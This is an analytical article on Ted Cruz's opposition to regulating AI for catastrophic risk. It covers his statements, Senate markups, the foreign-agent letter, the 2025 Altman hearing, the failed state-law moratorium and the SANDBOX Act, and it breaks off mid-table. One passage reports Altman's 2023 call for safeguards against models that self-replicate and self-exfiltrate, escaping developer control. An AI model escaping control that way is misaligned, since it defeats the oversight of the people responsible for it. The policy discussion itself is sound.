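# Ted Cruz and other congressional skeptics of regulating AI for catastrophic risk

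## Cruz's case against "doomsday" AI regulation, 2023–2024

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas who became chairman of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation in January 2025, has been a leading opponent in Congress of regulating artificial intelligence to prevent catastrophes. In this debate, catastrophic risk is the possibility that an AI system causes or enables very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths or the failure of vital infrastructure. Extinction risk, also called existential risk, is the extreme case, in which AI ends humanity. Cruz developed most of his case in 2023 and 2024, well before two researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned of human extinction and growing numbers of lawmakers began to call for new rules, as Reuters reported in *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026).

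To reduce catastrophic risk, legislators can require a company to get a government license before it builds or releases a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. They can also require the company or an outside evaluator to test a model for dangerous abilities before release. Some proposals add a dedicated agency to run the licensing or testing. Cruz's main objection is that all of these measures apply before anyone has been hurt. He prefers what he calls light-touch regulation, which relies on existing law and narrow new rules.

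### The Commerce Committee and its chairman

Most of these proposals would pass through Cruz's committee. Under Rule XXV of the *Standing Rules of the Senate*, the Commerce Committee handles legislation on interstate commerce, communications, consumer products, standards and measurement, and science and technology policy. It also oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that develops technical standards, and the White House science office, according to AIP's *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee*.

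A committee chairman cannot pass a bill alone but has a large say in whether it gets a vote. Senators amend and vote on bills at a meeting called a markup, and the chairman may call extra meetings at will. If the chairman refuses to hold one, three members can request it in writing, and a majority of the committee can then force it. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Rules Affecting Committees* describes this procedure as rarely used, though the threat of it may push a chairman to act. Sending a bill to the full Senate requires a majority vote, with a majority of the committee's members physically present.

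Cruz has less freedom with subpoenas. Early in 2025 he sought authority to issue them on his own, which would have let him compel technology executives to testify without Democratic consent. Some Republicans on the committee had doubts (Leonard, *Republicans question giving Cruz broad subpoena power*, 2025), and their disagreement probably explains why the committee adopted its rules late, according to Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025). Cruz did not get the authority. The committee's rule, printed in the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas*, requires the approval of the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. Without it, the chairman needs either 72 hours without an objection or a committee vote.

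Cruz was interested in AI before the current argument about regulating it. On 30 November 2016, as chairman of a Commerce subcommittee, he convened what he described as the first congressional hearing on AI. The witnesses included Greg Brockman, a cofounder of OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. Cruz spoke mostly about economic growth and the danger of losing leadership to China, but he also said that the technology "raises opportunities and potential threats at the same time," according to his office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. By February 2023 he was the full committee's ranking member, and he became its chairman after Republicans won the Senate in the 2024 elections.

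In between, his two main targets were President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and a group of bills that the committee took up on 31 July 2024. The order led NIST to create an AI Safety Institute, whose staff were to study how to measure AI safety, evaluate models and write guidelines, as the government-technology outlet MeriTalk reported. DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) lists ten AI bills in the group, including one of Cruz's own. The most prominent, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have written the institute into statute, so that a new president could not abolish it by revoking an order.

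The institute's bill would not have created a licensing regime. The institute's standards would have been voluntary, according to Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), and DLA Piper's summaries of the ten bills mention no requirement for government approval before release. A bill from Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar came closest to a mandate. It would have required companies deploying "critical-impact" AI to carry out detailed risk assessments, according to the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

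### The September 2023 statement

Cruz made his general case a month before the executive order, in a written statement for a subcommittee hearing on transparency in AI. The statement appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth*. He begins by saying that AI is decades old and already useful for autocorrecting texts and detecting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. He then complains of "Terminator-style fearmongering" and gives two examples: AI that builds a weapon of mass destruction, and AI that becomes sentient and destroys humanity. He responds that AI is "computer code developed by humans," not "a murderous robot," and that humans are responsible for how it is used.

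Cruz's point about human responsibility addresses who is to blame, but the people he is criticizing are mostly worried about danger. If a terrorist used a model to design a pathogen, a human would be responsible, as Cruz says, but people would still die. His point has more force against fears of a sentient machine than against fears of AI used as a weapon. Even there it proves little, because software can do things its programmers neither intended nor foresaw. The point does support a preference for punishing misuse over restricting the tool, which makes sense when the harm is small enough for courts to deal with afterwards.

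Cruz writes that the Biden administration and some members of Congress "have embraced doomsday AI scenarios" to justify licensing, an agency "to police computer code," and mandatory impact assessments like those in federal environmental law. He calls such guardrails cumbersome and often infeasible, especially for startups.

"I don't discount that there are some risks," Cruz writes, and he lists three that colleagues had raised with him: misinformation, discrimination and security. He says these "present challenges," but he has trouble seeing them as existential, "or even worthy of new regulation." Hardly anyone who worries about extinction has discrimination in mind, so their case does not depend on whether discrimination is an existential risk. Security is different, because an attack on a power grid or a water system could be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. Cruz does not explain why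 he groups it with the lesser worries.

Cruz proposes that Congress review existing law, much of which already applies to AI, instead of writing new rules. His examples are the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which protects consumer data, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination. He is right that a lender cannot escape either law by handing a decision to software. But neither law has much to do with a pathogen or a failed power grid. Cruz also reads existing law narrowly when it comes to model developers. He calls the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI "a clear abuse of authority" and says such policing would need a new statute.

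That statute would have to come from Congress, and Cruz thinks Congress is not up to it. "To me, the biggest existential risk we face is ourselves," he writes, because members understand so little about AI that they will do more harm than good. He therefore suggests a pause on regulation instead of a pause on AI development. Of all his arguments in the statement this one seems to me the hardest to dismiss, 

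since a bad statute can outlast the ignorance that produced it. But ignorance is also a reason to find out more. The AI Safety Institute's job was to test models and improve the measurement of their risks, and ten months later Cruz tried to strike it from the bill.

Cruz closes the statement by recalling past fears of automobiles, recorded sound, typewriters and weaving machines. He writes that "the panics have generally not borne out" and that each time "we adapted." He also compares AI to the lightly regulated internet of the 1990s and warns about losing the race to China.

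The record Cruz cites is real, and it is a fair reason to discount alarm about new technology in general, but it is weaker evidence about catastrophe. Typewriters could not have killed millions of people, so their harmlessness is little evidence about a technology that might. History also could not contain a correct forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Automobiles are an awkward example because they did kill a great many people, and Americans adapted partly by regulating them. The U.S. Senate assigns both highway safety and civil aviation to Cruz's own committee. Cruz could answer that safety rules for cars came after decades of driving, when engineers knew what went wrong. The disagreement is then about whether the first serious AI failures will be small enough to learn from.

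Cruz published his statement with excerpts from three think tanks, not all of which agree with him about when regulation is justified. The R Street Institute objects to testing before release on practical grounds, because developers update some systems weekly or even daily and an audit could be obsolete before it is finished. The libertarian Cato Institute opposes broad rules but accepts targeted ones for harms "certain or highly likely to be catastrophic or irreversible." The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation argues that the risk from AI should be comparable to what the government allows for other products. These last two standards conflict in the case most relevant here, a product with a small chance of causing mass deaths. If that chance were one percent, Cato's test would leave the product unregulated, while the foundation's would keep it off the market.

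### The regulatory-capture argument of July 2024

By the following summer Cruz had added an account of why the warnings were so common. Regulatory capture is the bending of regulation to serve the companies it is meant to control, often by shutting out their competitors. In his opening statement at the July markup, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

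1. The existential dangers of AI are theoretical, because "we've never actually seen such damage from AI."
2. Wealthy AI entrepreneurs and their corporate allies advertise these dangers anyway, and ask the government to save them from their own products.
3. Their companies place former employees in the executive branch and in Congress, where they write the frameworks and the bills.
4. The companies applaud the new bureaucracy, which protects large incumbents from competition.

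Cruz concludes that the regulation is "a tale as old as time: regulatory capture" and will enrich consultants and contractors while innovation moves to China.

Cruz's claim that the dangers are theoretical was accurate in the sense he intended, since no AI system had caused a catastrophe by July 2024. But ChatGPT had then been public for less than two years, and so short a record is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10 percent a year, which almost everyone would find intolerable, two years would still pass without one 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The record also comes from older models, which lacked the abilities that the warnings concern. Regulators did have no accidents to study, which makes precise rules hard to write, but that is a better argument for measurement than for doing nothing.

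Cruz's own bill at the same markup, the Take It Down Act, shows the kind of AI law he likes. The bill, which he wrote with Klobuchar, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and requires websites to remove them on notice. The harm is familiar and already has victims, so Congress can fit the remedy to it. He asks for AI legislation that is "incremental and targeted" in the same way. This approach is hard to apply to catastrophic risk, because the catastrophe would have to happen before Congress had grounds to pass a law to prevent it.

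Cruz had some evidence for his point about corporate enthusiasm. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all endorsed the Future of AI Innovation Act in the days before the markup, Transformer reported. Their motives are a good reason to give their testimony less weight, but a company that would profit from a rule against a danger may still be describing the danger correctly.

Many of the people who warn of catastrophic AI risk also have no AI company to protect. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, endorsed several of the markup bills in *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024). A critical article in Salon (2024) traces the fear of extinction to two movements: rationalism, which is devoted to clear reasoning, and effective altruism, whose followers try to do the most good with the resources they have. Members of both were writing about the danger before there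 were products to sell. The article also gives Cruz's suspicion some support, because many of the believers went on to work for the leading AI companies. This makes it hard to separate independent witnesses from interested ones, but the order of events does not fit the idea that companies invented the fear to win favorable rules.

In the statement, Cruz did not name any former employees in government or any company that had placed them, so readers cannot check the claim from what he said. The main bill's sponsors included the Republicans Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker. Thune, who had his own AI bill in the package, wanted "basic rules of the road" that would also "limit government intervention," according to his office's *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024).

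The last step, that incumbents gain, is sound economics when the rule is a license. Compliance costs a large company a smaller share of its revenue than it costs a startup, and a license can keep the startup out altogether. A voluntary standard disadvantages startups much less, because they can ignore it. Cruz worried that voluntary standards would become mandatory. He objected that the executive order had NIST guiding other agencies and private industry on standards "by which to regulate AI," and he called the new body a "radical AI Safety Institute" run by political officials and people from big technology companies, MeriTalk reported. Guidance sometimes becomes law, so the worry is reasonable. Congress could address it by stating in the bill that the standards may not bind anyone, or by applying any binding duty only to the largest developers, but Cruz proposed to remove the institute.

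That amendment failed. So did another that would have barred the president from regulating or overseeing the AI industry "unless explicitly authorized by an Act of Congress," as DLA Piper reported. Cruz had said in 2023 that Congress understood too little to legislate, so the amendment and his view together would have left almost no one in the federal government free to write new rules for a catastrophic risk. The committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act by voice vote. The CREATE AI Act, which would fund shared computing resources for researchers, was the only AI bill to go to a roll call, and it passed 19 to 7, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024).

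Cruz did win one amendment, on a different subject. It told the president to bar federal agencies from issuing AI guidance that called for systems "designed in an equitable way" or for assessments of unequal effects on different groups. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a data scientist at Brown University, said the amendment gutted the executive order as well as the bill. A spokesperson for the committee's Democrats said the chair, Maria Cantwell, had accepted it to avoid delay and expected to have chances to fix the bill later, IT Brew (2024) reported.

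Later critics of AI regulation have made the capture argument more personally. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a manufactured campaign. He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces much of the money to a few donors in the effective altruism movement, including the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn, according to Fortune (2025). Cruz makes no such claim in his two statements. He uses "doomsday" and "fearmongering" but never "doomer," the dismissive label for people who expect a catastrophe, and he mentions neither effective altruism nor any funder.

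### The foreign-agent letter

On 21 November 2024, two weeks after the election, Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that studies AI policy. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he argued that the centre should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. Under the act, people who carry out political activities in the United States on behalf of a foreign principal, such as a foreign government or organization, must register with the Justice Department and disclose the relationship. Political activities include almost any attempt to influence federal officials or the public on policy.

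Cruz easily showed that the centre engaged in political activity. Its staff had commented on proposed federal policies, spoken at a Senate forum on AI and lobbied policymakers in Washington. That same week, the centre was hosting a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute on safety frameworks for frontier models. Cruz also argued pre-emptively that an exemption for academic and scientific work covers only groups that do nothing else.

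Cruz had a harder time showing that the centre acted for a foreign principal. At one point he wrote that the centre "qualifies as a 'principal of a foreign agent,'" which reverses the relationship, since the agent is the one who must register. If he meant that the principal was the British government, his evidence was a shared conference and some research collaborations, neither of which shows that British officials directed or paid for the centre's work in Washington. In *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024), the law firm Wiley Rein instead took him to mean that the centre's American branch was a shell controlled by its foreign leadership. Cruz had more evidence for this claim, including a "virtual office" in the United States and a director who lived in Britain, but he would still have needed to show that the branch did the lobbying on its parent's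 behalf.

The letter also does not fit well with the capture argument Cruz had made four months earlier. In July he had described the people behind the warnings as AI companies that wanted regulation, but in November he described them as "technocrats and academics" and European governments who wanted to impose it on American companies and control what people could say online. His chief example was Yoshua Bengio, the academic computer scientist who led an international report on AI safety. Companies and academics can want the same rule for different reasons, but the theory that the warnings are a sales technique does not fit Bengio well. The dangers Cruz singled out for criticism were disinformation, bias and harm to the environment. He put the "severe risks" on the conference's agenda in quotation marks and did not discuss them.

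Cruz asked the Justice Department for three sets of documents by 12 December: any record of the centre's registration, any correspondence between the centre and the department about registering, and the department's communications with the centre and other foreign counterparts under the department's own AI initiative. The centre replied that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required, Martin Coulter of Reuters reported. The department did not immediately respond to FedScoop's questions for *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*, and neither that article nor Wiley Rein's alert of 6 December mentions any action against the centre.

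After becoming chairman, Cruz opened a similar inquiry into the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that had helped create an AI bill in the Texas legislature. He demanded to know whether it had used federal grant money to promote state AI laws, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*.

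## The May 2025 Altman hearing and the attempt to halt state AI laws

Cruz was also thinking about state AI laws when he convened the full Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025 for a hearing on "winning the AI race." The hearing was meant to examine how "removing regulatory barriers on the AI supply chain" could speed up innovation and secure American dominance, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025). Cruz thus assumed that the barriers should be removed. All four witnesses ran companies with a stake in AI regulation: Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD; Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI; and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft.

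### The hearing

Cruz said in his opening statement, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), that "America has to beat China in the AI race." He described a choice between American entrepreneurial freedom and "the command and control policies of Europe." He said President Biden's executive order had "cast AI as dangerous and opaque" and had inspired similar efforts in state legislatures. He objected even to government guidance documents, which he called "seemingly something out of Orwell," and complained that many companies "foolishly" supported such paternalism. A year earlier he had instead accused AI companies of acting out of self-interest by seeking regulatory capture. He also promised a bill to create a regulatory sandbox.

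Cruz asked each witness whether America or China was winning. All four said America was ahead, but none thought its lead was safe. Altman said that the best American models led by "not a huge amount of time," as the journalist Lima-Strong reported in *Transcript* (2025). Su said China was catching up in chips despite restrictions on its access to advanced technology. Intrator worried about getting permits and power for very large projects. Smith expected the race to remain close. He thought the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted, because 78 percent of people live outside both countries.

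Cruz then asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process" would be. Altman answered that it would be "disastrous," and Su and Smith agreed. The question's wording made any other answer difficult. Cruz's example was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill about catastrophic harm from the largest models, which he said had been "overwhelmingly defeated." In fact, the legislature passed the bill and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, as Cruz correctly said in a June interview that The Daily BS republished from the Daily Caller News Foundation.

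The Democrats mostly argued about how to win. Maria Cantwell, the ranking member, did not explicitly rebut Cruz's picture of AI governance, according to the IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*. She said "I am all for winning" and argued that common technical standards would help American companies move faster, as they had on the early internet. When she asked whether NIST should set standards, three witnesses said yes. Altman said "I don't think we need it," but that it could help. Cruz later replied that "standards" is often a code word for regulations. Brian Schatz of Hawaii said he didn't think anyone on his side was proposing European-style preapproval. Tammy Duckworth of Illinois thought the real self-sabotage was the Trump administration's cuts to research, and asked whether the people making them would have spared the project that created the internet.

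Senators and witnesses mentioned the possibility that AI could end humanity only in asides. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, joked that he slept better about "Terminator and Skynet" with the four witnesses in charge. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked Altman about "the singularity," a hypothetical point at which AI helps to build its own successors and progress accelerates out of control. Altman said he was excited but recommended "humility and some caution."

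Lesser catastrophes came up a little more seriously. Sheehy said the scariest thing about AI was that a non-state group could win the race. Smith, in an answer about chip exports, said the rules should preclude using a model "to create the next pandemic, a biological weapon, a nuclear weapon." Cruz had dismissed talk of weapons of mass destruction as fearmongering in 2023, but Smith, a witness he had invited, treated them as an ordinary matter for regulation. Cruz then moved on to his last question.

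### Altman's change of position

Two years earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for roughly what he now called disastrous. He did so at a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2023). His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), proposed "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. Asked what he would do first, he said he would form an agency that issues licenses and "can take that license away," according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). SecurityWeek reported that he also wanted safeguards to block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild," meaning copy themselves and escape their developer's control.

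In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was confident it would reach artificial general intelligence, loosely a system that works at human level in many fields, during President Trump's term. He wrote that its capabilities would "create new risk areas" and that OpenAI therefore tested its models relentlessly. He asked for more chips, energy and data centers, but not for licensing.

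When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, but added that he had become more afraid of policy going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works." He did not say what he had learned. His answer to Cruz does not strictly contradict his 2023 proposal, because the proposal covered only the most capable models and Cruz had asked about prior approval for AI in general. Still, Altman did not mention that threshold when he could have.

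Cruz had treated the companies' calls for regulation as self-serving. OpenAI also stood to gain from Altman's opposition to licensing in 2025, when the company had more than 500 million weekly users and was building what he called the largest AI training facility in the world. By Cruz's own standard, that opposition deserves as much skepticism as Altman's earlier support for licensing.

### The internet analogy

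Cruz's argument at the hearing has five premises. Light rules in the 1990s made American internet companies dominant, and AI resembles the early internet. Regulation slows developers down. If American developers slow down, China wins, and a Chinese victory would be worse than the risks of moving fast.

Cruz made the historical argument most fully in a 2024 article with Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator from Texas. Kraus, who once worked for the Center for AI Policy, examines it along with Cruz's other arguments in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (2026). Cruz and Gramm credit President Clinton's "hands-off approach" with extraordinary growth. Clinton's administration held that the private sector should lead, and he signed a 1996 law that shielded online platforms from liability and a 1998 law that temporarily barred new state taxes on internet access. The R Street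 Institute, which favors the same model for AI, told a House subcommittee that these policies let new technologies be "born free," with regulators responding flexibly to problems afterwards.

This history is partly right, but Kraus notes that Clinton's government also sued Microsoft under antitrust law and imposed privacy rules to protect children. Most major European technology rules came long after American companies had become dominant, so they cannot account for much of America's lead over Europe in technology. Cruz himself attributed part of America's economic lead over Europe to shale oil and gas. Smith said at the hearing that the country's chief advantage for 50 years had been attracting the world's best people and giving them access to venture capital.

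AI most resembles the early internet in commerce, where nobody in 1995 could have predicted which products would succeed. The comparison is weakest for worst-case harms, because a badly run website in 1998 could lose its customers' money or card numbers but could not help anyone start a pandemic.

Even the internet's record is worse than Cruz suggests. Kraus cites a 2024 survey in which 56 percent of teenagers who used social media said it hurt their sleep and 5 percent said it helped. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked Altman at the hearing whether the internet age had done a good job of protecting children. "I would say not particularly," Altman said.

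### Regulation, speed and China

Regulation can slow developers. Altman said OpenAI staff had an in-joke about announcing each new feature as "not available in the EU." Kraus cites a 2025 survey, commissioned by a trade association, in which 59 percent of small European technology businesses developing AI said regulation had delayed their products, against 44 percent of American developers. The difference is real, but smaller than one might expect from Cruz's contrast between freedom and command.

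The witnesses were most specific about permitting rules. Smith said Microsoft could typically get state and local permits for a data center in six to nine months, while the federal wetlands permit took 18 to 24 months. Intrator called permitting "excruciating." Congress could speed up construction without deciding whether developers must test their models for dangerous abilities. Requiring such tests might also add less delay than Cruz fears, because the leading companies already do some of this testing. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before releasing it.

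Speed matters to Cruz mainly because of China. In a September 2025 op-ed, *Will AI’s Future be American?*, he warned that China planned to embed AI in 90 percent of its economy by 2030. But some rules strengthen the American position. Kraus mentions the CHIPS Act, a complex law that supports American chip manufacturing, and a proposal by Republican senator Tom Cotton to require location tracking in advanced chips. Export controls are also regulation, and they are meant to slow China directly. Cruz opposed Biden's rule limiting the spread of AI chips abroad, but he told the witnesses that rescinding it did not necessarily mean having no restrictions, and all four witnesses accepted some restrictions.

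Safety rules might also help by making people more willing to use American AI, a possibility Kraus raises. Smith said the country needed to "win the trust of the rest of the world." When Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, asked whether other countries would set standards if America did not, Smith said that most sizable American companies now follow European privacy rules even at home because Europe passed a privacy law and America didn't. "You cannot be in the game if you do nothing," he said. The trust argument is more speculative than the one about export controls, since nobody at the hearing showed that safety rules increase sales.

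The last premise is the most important for catastrophic risk. Cruz said in September 2025 that if China won, AI would become "a tool for global surveillance and control," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*. That is a serious harm, but Cruz doesn't say how large the risks of speed are, so he hasn't shown that it outweighs them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety law lowered America's chance of winning by ten percentage points and the chance of a catastrophe by one point. Rejecting the law would then make sense only if the catastrophe were less than ten times as bad as losing, which is hard to believe if the catastrophe is extinction.

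Cruz's best reply is that an American law does not bind Chinese developers, who could cause the same catastrophe. This reduces the law's benefit, perhaps by a lot. But officials in Beijing can reason the same way about American developers, and then each country uses the other's haste to justify its own. Winning such a race would not protect Americans from a catastrophe caused by an American system.

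Representative Jodey Arrington, a Republican from Lubbock, Texas, made a more careful version of the argument at the Texas Tribune Festival on 26 September 2026. He said the country should start by "erring on the side of innovation and winning the race" (Foxhall and Dey, *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says*, 2026). He accepted "managing the risk responsibly" but said that "zero risk means we lose." He also rejected UN-style governance of AI because he does not trust China. Licensing and testing would not bring the risk to zero either, so his slogan doesn't specify how much risk is too much.

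Chris Hyams, the former chief executive of the job site Indeed, objected on the same stage that America does not have to choose between regulating AI and beating China. He said that China regulates the use of AI tightly and that many of its innovations are based on American models. If America slowed down, he argued, China would slow down too, like a water skier behind a motor boat. Cruz had claimed the opposite about Chinese regulation in his November 2024 letter to the attorney general, writing that China was building "Chinese-built AI ecosystems" instead of imposing onerous rules, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*.

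Hyams's image fits only as long as China depends on the American lead. Su warned in 2025 that engineers facing constraints find other ways of doing things, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. A short American delay would probably do less harm than Cruz and Arrington suppose, but a long one could let China catch up and then continue on its own.

### The patchwork and the moratorium

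In his last question on 8 May, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support "a 10 year learning period" on comprehensive state AI regulation, or some other form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The phrase had been in use for at least a month. Thierer (2025) had proposed the idea to a House committee on behalf of the R Street Institute in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*.

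The case for preemption is that 50 states may write 50 different laws. Altman told Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, that this patchwork would be "quite bad," and none of the other witnesses disagreed. Intrator feared that a state could stop a company from making full use of an expensive data center it had already built. Europe's experience gives Cruz's argument some support. Kraus thinks the argument is stronger when Cruz blames the differences among the 27 member states' rules, which make it hard for a European company to grow across borders.

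But the patchwork argument supports any single federal rule, including a demanding licensing law. The witnesses' answers to Cruz reflected this. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but he liked the idea of one light-touch federal approach. Su wanted "really thoughtful regulation" at the federal level. Smith hoped the federal government would lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews," which are close to what Cruz had been attacking that morning.

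The moratorium that followed had no such federal rules attached. The House passed a ten-year version in its budget bill in May, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium*. The Senate could pass that bill by a simple majority through reconciliation, but the Byrd Rule keeps provisions that aren't mainly about the budget out of such bills. Cruz's version therefore would have required a state to pause its AI laws to stay eligible for additional funds from a federal broadband program, as Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* explains. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, concluded that this version complied.

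At the hearing, Cruz had cited as precedent a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes that he said Congress enacted in 1998. The original moratorium lasted three years, after which Congress had to decide whether to renew it. It also stopped states from collecting certain taxes, a much smaller restriction than stopping them from protecting residents against a product.

Tying the ban to broadband grants solved a procedural problem but created political opposition. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some Republicans thought their states already had valuable AI laws, and some disliked putting popular internet grants at risk. According to Inside Privacy, opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and legislators from all 50 states. Broadband Breakfast reported that large technology companies had pushed for the ban. Their support is in tension with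 Cruz's later claim in the op-ed that only "Big Tech, with its armies of lawyers and lobbyists," can cope with a patchwork of state laws, since large companies would have a reason to keep the patchwork if it shut out their smaller competitors.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led Senate opposition to the moratorium. She wanted to protect state laws on child safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice. On the Saturday before the vote, Cruz told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the ELVIS Act was safe because the moratorium did not cover laws of general applicability. He added that any Republican who voted to strip the moratorium would be giving "a massive gift to communist China."

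That weekend Cruz negotiated a compromise with Blackburn that cut the pause to five years and exempted some state laws, including those on child safety and artists' voices. Critics pointed out that even exempted laws could still be blocked if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, as Brown and O'Brien reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025). Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday night, citing "problems with the language," and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision.

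The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. on 1 July 2025. Cruz voted for it, three days after his remark about the gift to China. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the broader budget bill, cast the only vote against it. Cruz said that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. He blamed China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups," among others. Brown and O'Brien noted that he did not mention the Republican governors and attorneys general.

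The moratorium was less unpopular among Republican senators than the margin suggests. Once the deal had collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had little to gain by losing a recorded vote, and Jim Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media said that hours earlier the provision had looked as if it might survive. Steyer opposed the moratorium because, he said, it would have stopped states from protecting residents "while offering nothing in return at the federal level."

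Most of the public argument was about protecting children and musicians, but the vote also mattered for catastrophic risk. Less than three months later, California enacted SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Under Cruz's original version, a state that wanted the additional broadband money would have had to leave such a law unenforced for ten years.

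Supporters of preemption next tried to add it to the annual defense bill and failed again, according to Kraus. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal officials to challenge certain state AI laws and to consider withholding federal funds, including some broadband money, from states that keep them. The order revived the financial pressure in Cruz's proposal without a vote in Congress. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The federal government would have to persuade a court that the law was invalid or withhold enough money to make the state give in. Cruz therefore still needed a statute, and preemption became one of his aims in the negotiations of 2026.

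## The SANDBOX Act and Cruz's framework for AI law

On 10 September 2025, ten weeks after the Senate stripped the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill, Cruz released a framework for federal AI legislation. He summarized its five pillars that morning at a subcommittee hearing, transcribed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). The first pillar is faster innovation, through quicker permits for AI infrastructure and fewer rules for entrepreneurs. The second protects free speech from government censorship, and the third prevents a patchwork of burdensome state regulation. The fourth deals with "nefarious uses" such as scams against the elderly. The fifth defends "human value and dignity," which includes opposing AI-driven eugenics, according to Common Dreams. Cruz said the list was not exhaustive, and he did not mention catastrophic risk.

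The SANDBOX Act, S. 2750, was the first bill to come out of the framework. A regulatory sandbox lets companies test products under supervision while regulators waive or modify chosen rules. Britain started one for financial technology in 2016, Wyoming and Arizona followed in 2019, and Utah opened one to all industries in 2021, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. Cruz's version would cover nearly every federal agency, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would run it.

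### How a waiver would work

The *SANDBOX Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would give the director of OSTP a year to open the program. Companies could then ask for relief from almost any federal agency rule, including guidance documents and rules that Congress ordered the agency to write. Kraus points out that they could not ask for relief from a statute or a state law.

An applicant must be subject to federal jurisdiction and have a business in the United States, or plan to set one up within 180 days of signing a waiver agreement. The bill covers any "business model or production method" that uses AI even in part, so a company outside the AI industry, such as a bakery that schedules its ovens with AI, would qualify.

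The application must identify each rule the company wants waived or modified, explain why, and say for how long. It must also disclose any criminal convictions of senior managers and describe the benefits of the product, which may include the efficiency of the company's own operations. Finally, the company must explain why the benefits outweigh the reasonably foreseeable risks of the waiver and how it would reduce those risks. The bill defines three kinds:

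- A health and safety risk is one "likely to cause" bodily harm, death or a substantial adverse effect on someone's health.
- A risk of economic damage is one likely to cause "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer."
- An unfair or deceptive trade practice has the meaning it already has in federal consumer law.

The agency that enforces the rule weighs the request itself and makes the first decision. If it refuses, the company can appeal to the director of OSTP, who can overrule the agency.

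To see how long this takes, suppose a company wants an AI system to run its chemical plant overnight, but a federal rule requires a human operator on site. Suppose also that everyone uses all the time the bill allows, the agency refuses, and the company appeals a week later.

| Step | Time limit in the bill | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| OSTP receives the completed application | none | 0 |
| OSTP sends it to the agency | 14 days | 14 |
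| The agency's normal deadline | 90 days | 104 |
| The agency refuses, after one extension | 30 more days | 134 |
| The company appeals | none (one week assumed) | 141 |
| The director of OSTP grants the appeal | 60 days | 201 |
| The director provides a written agreement | 45 days | 246 |

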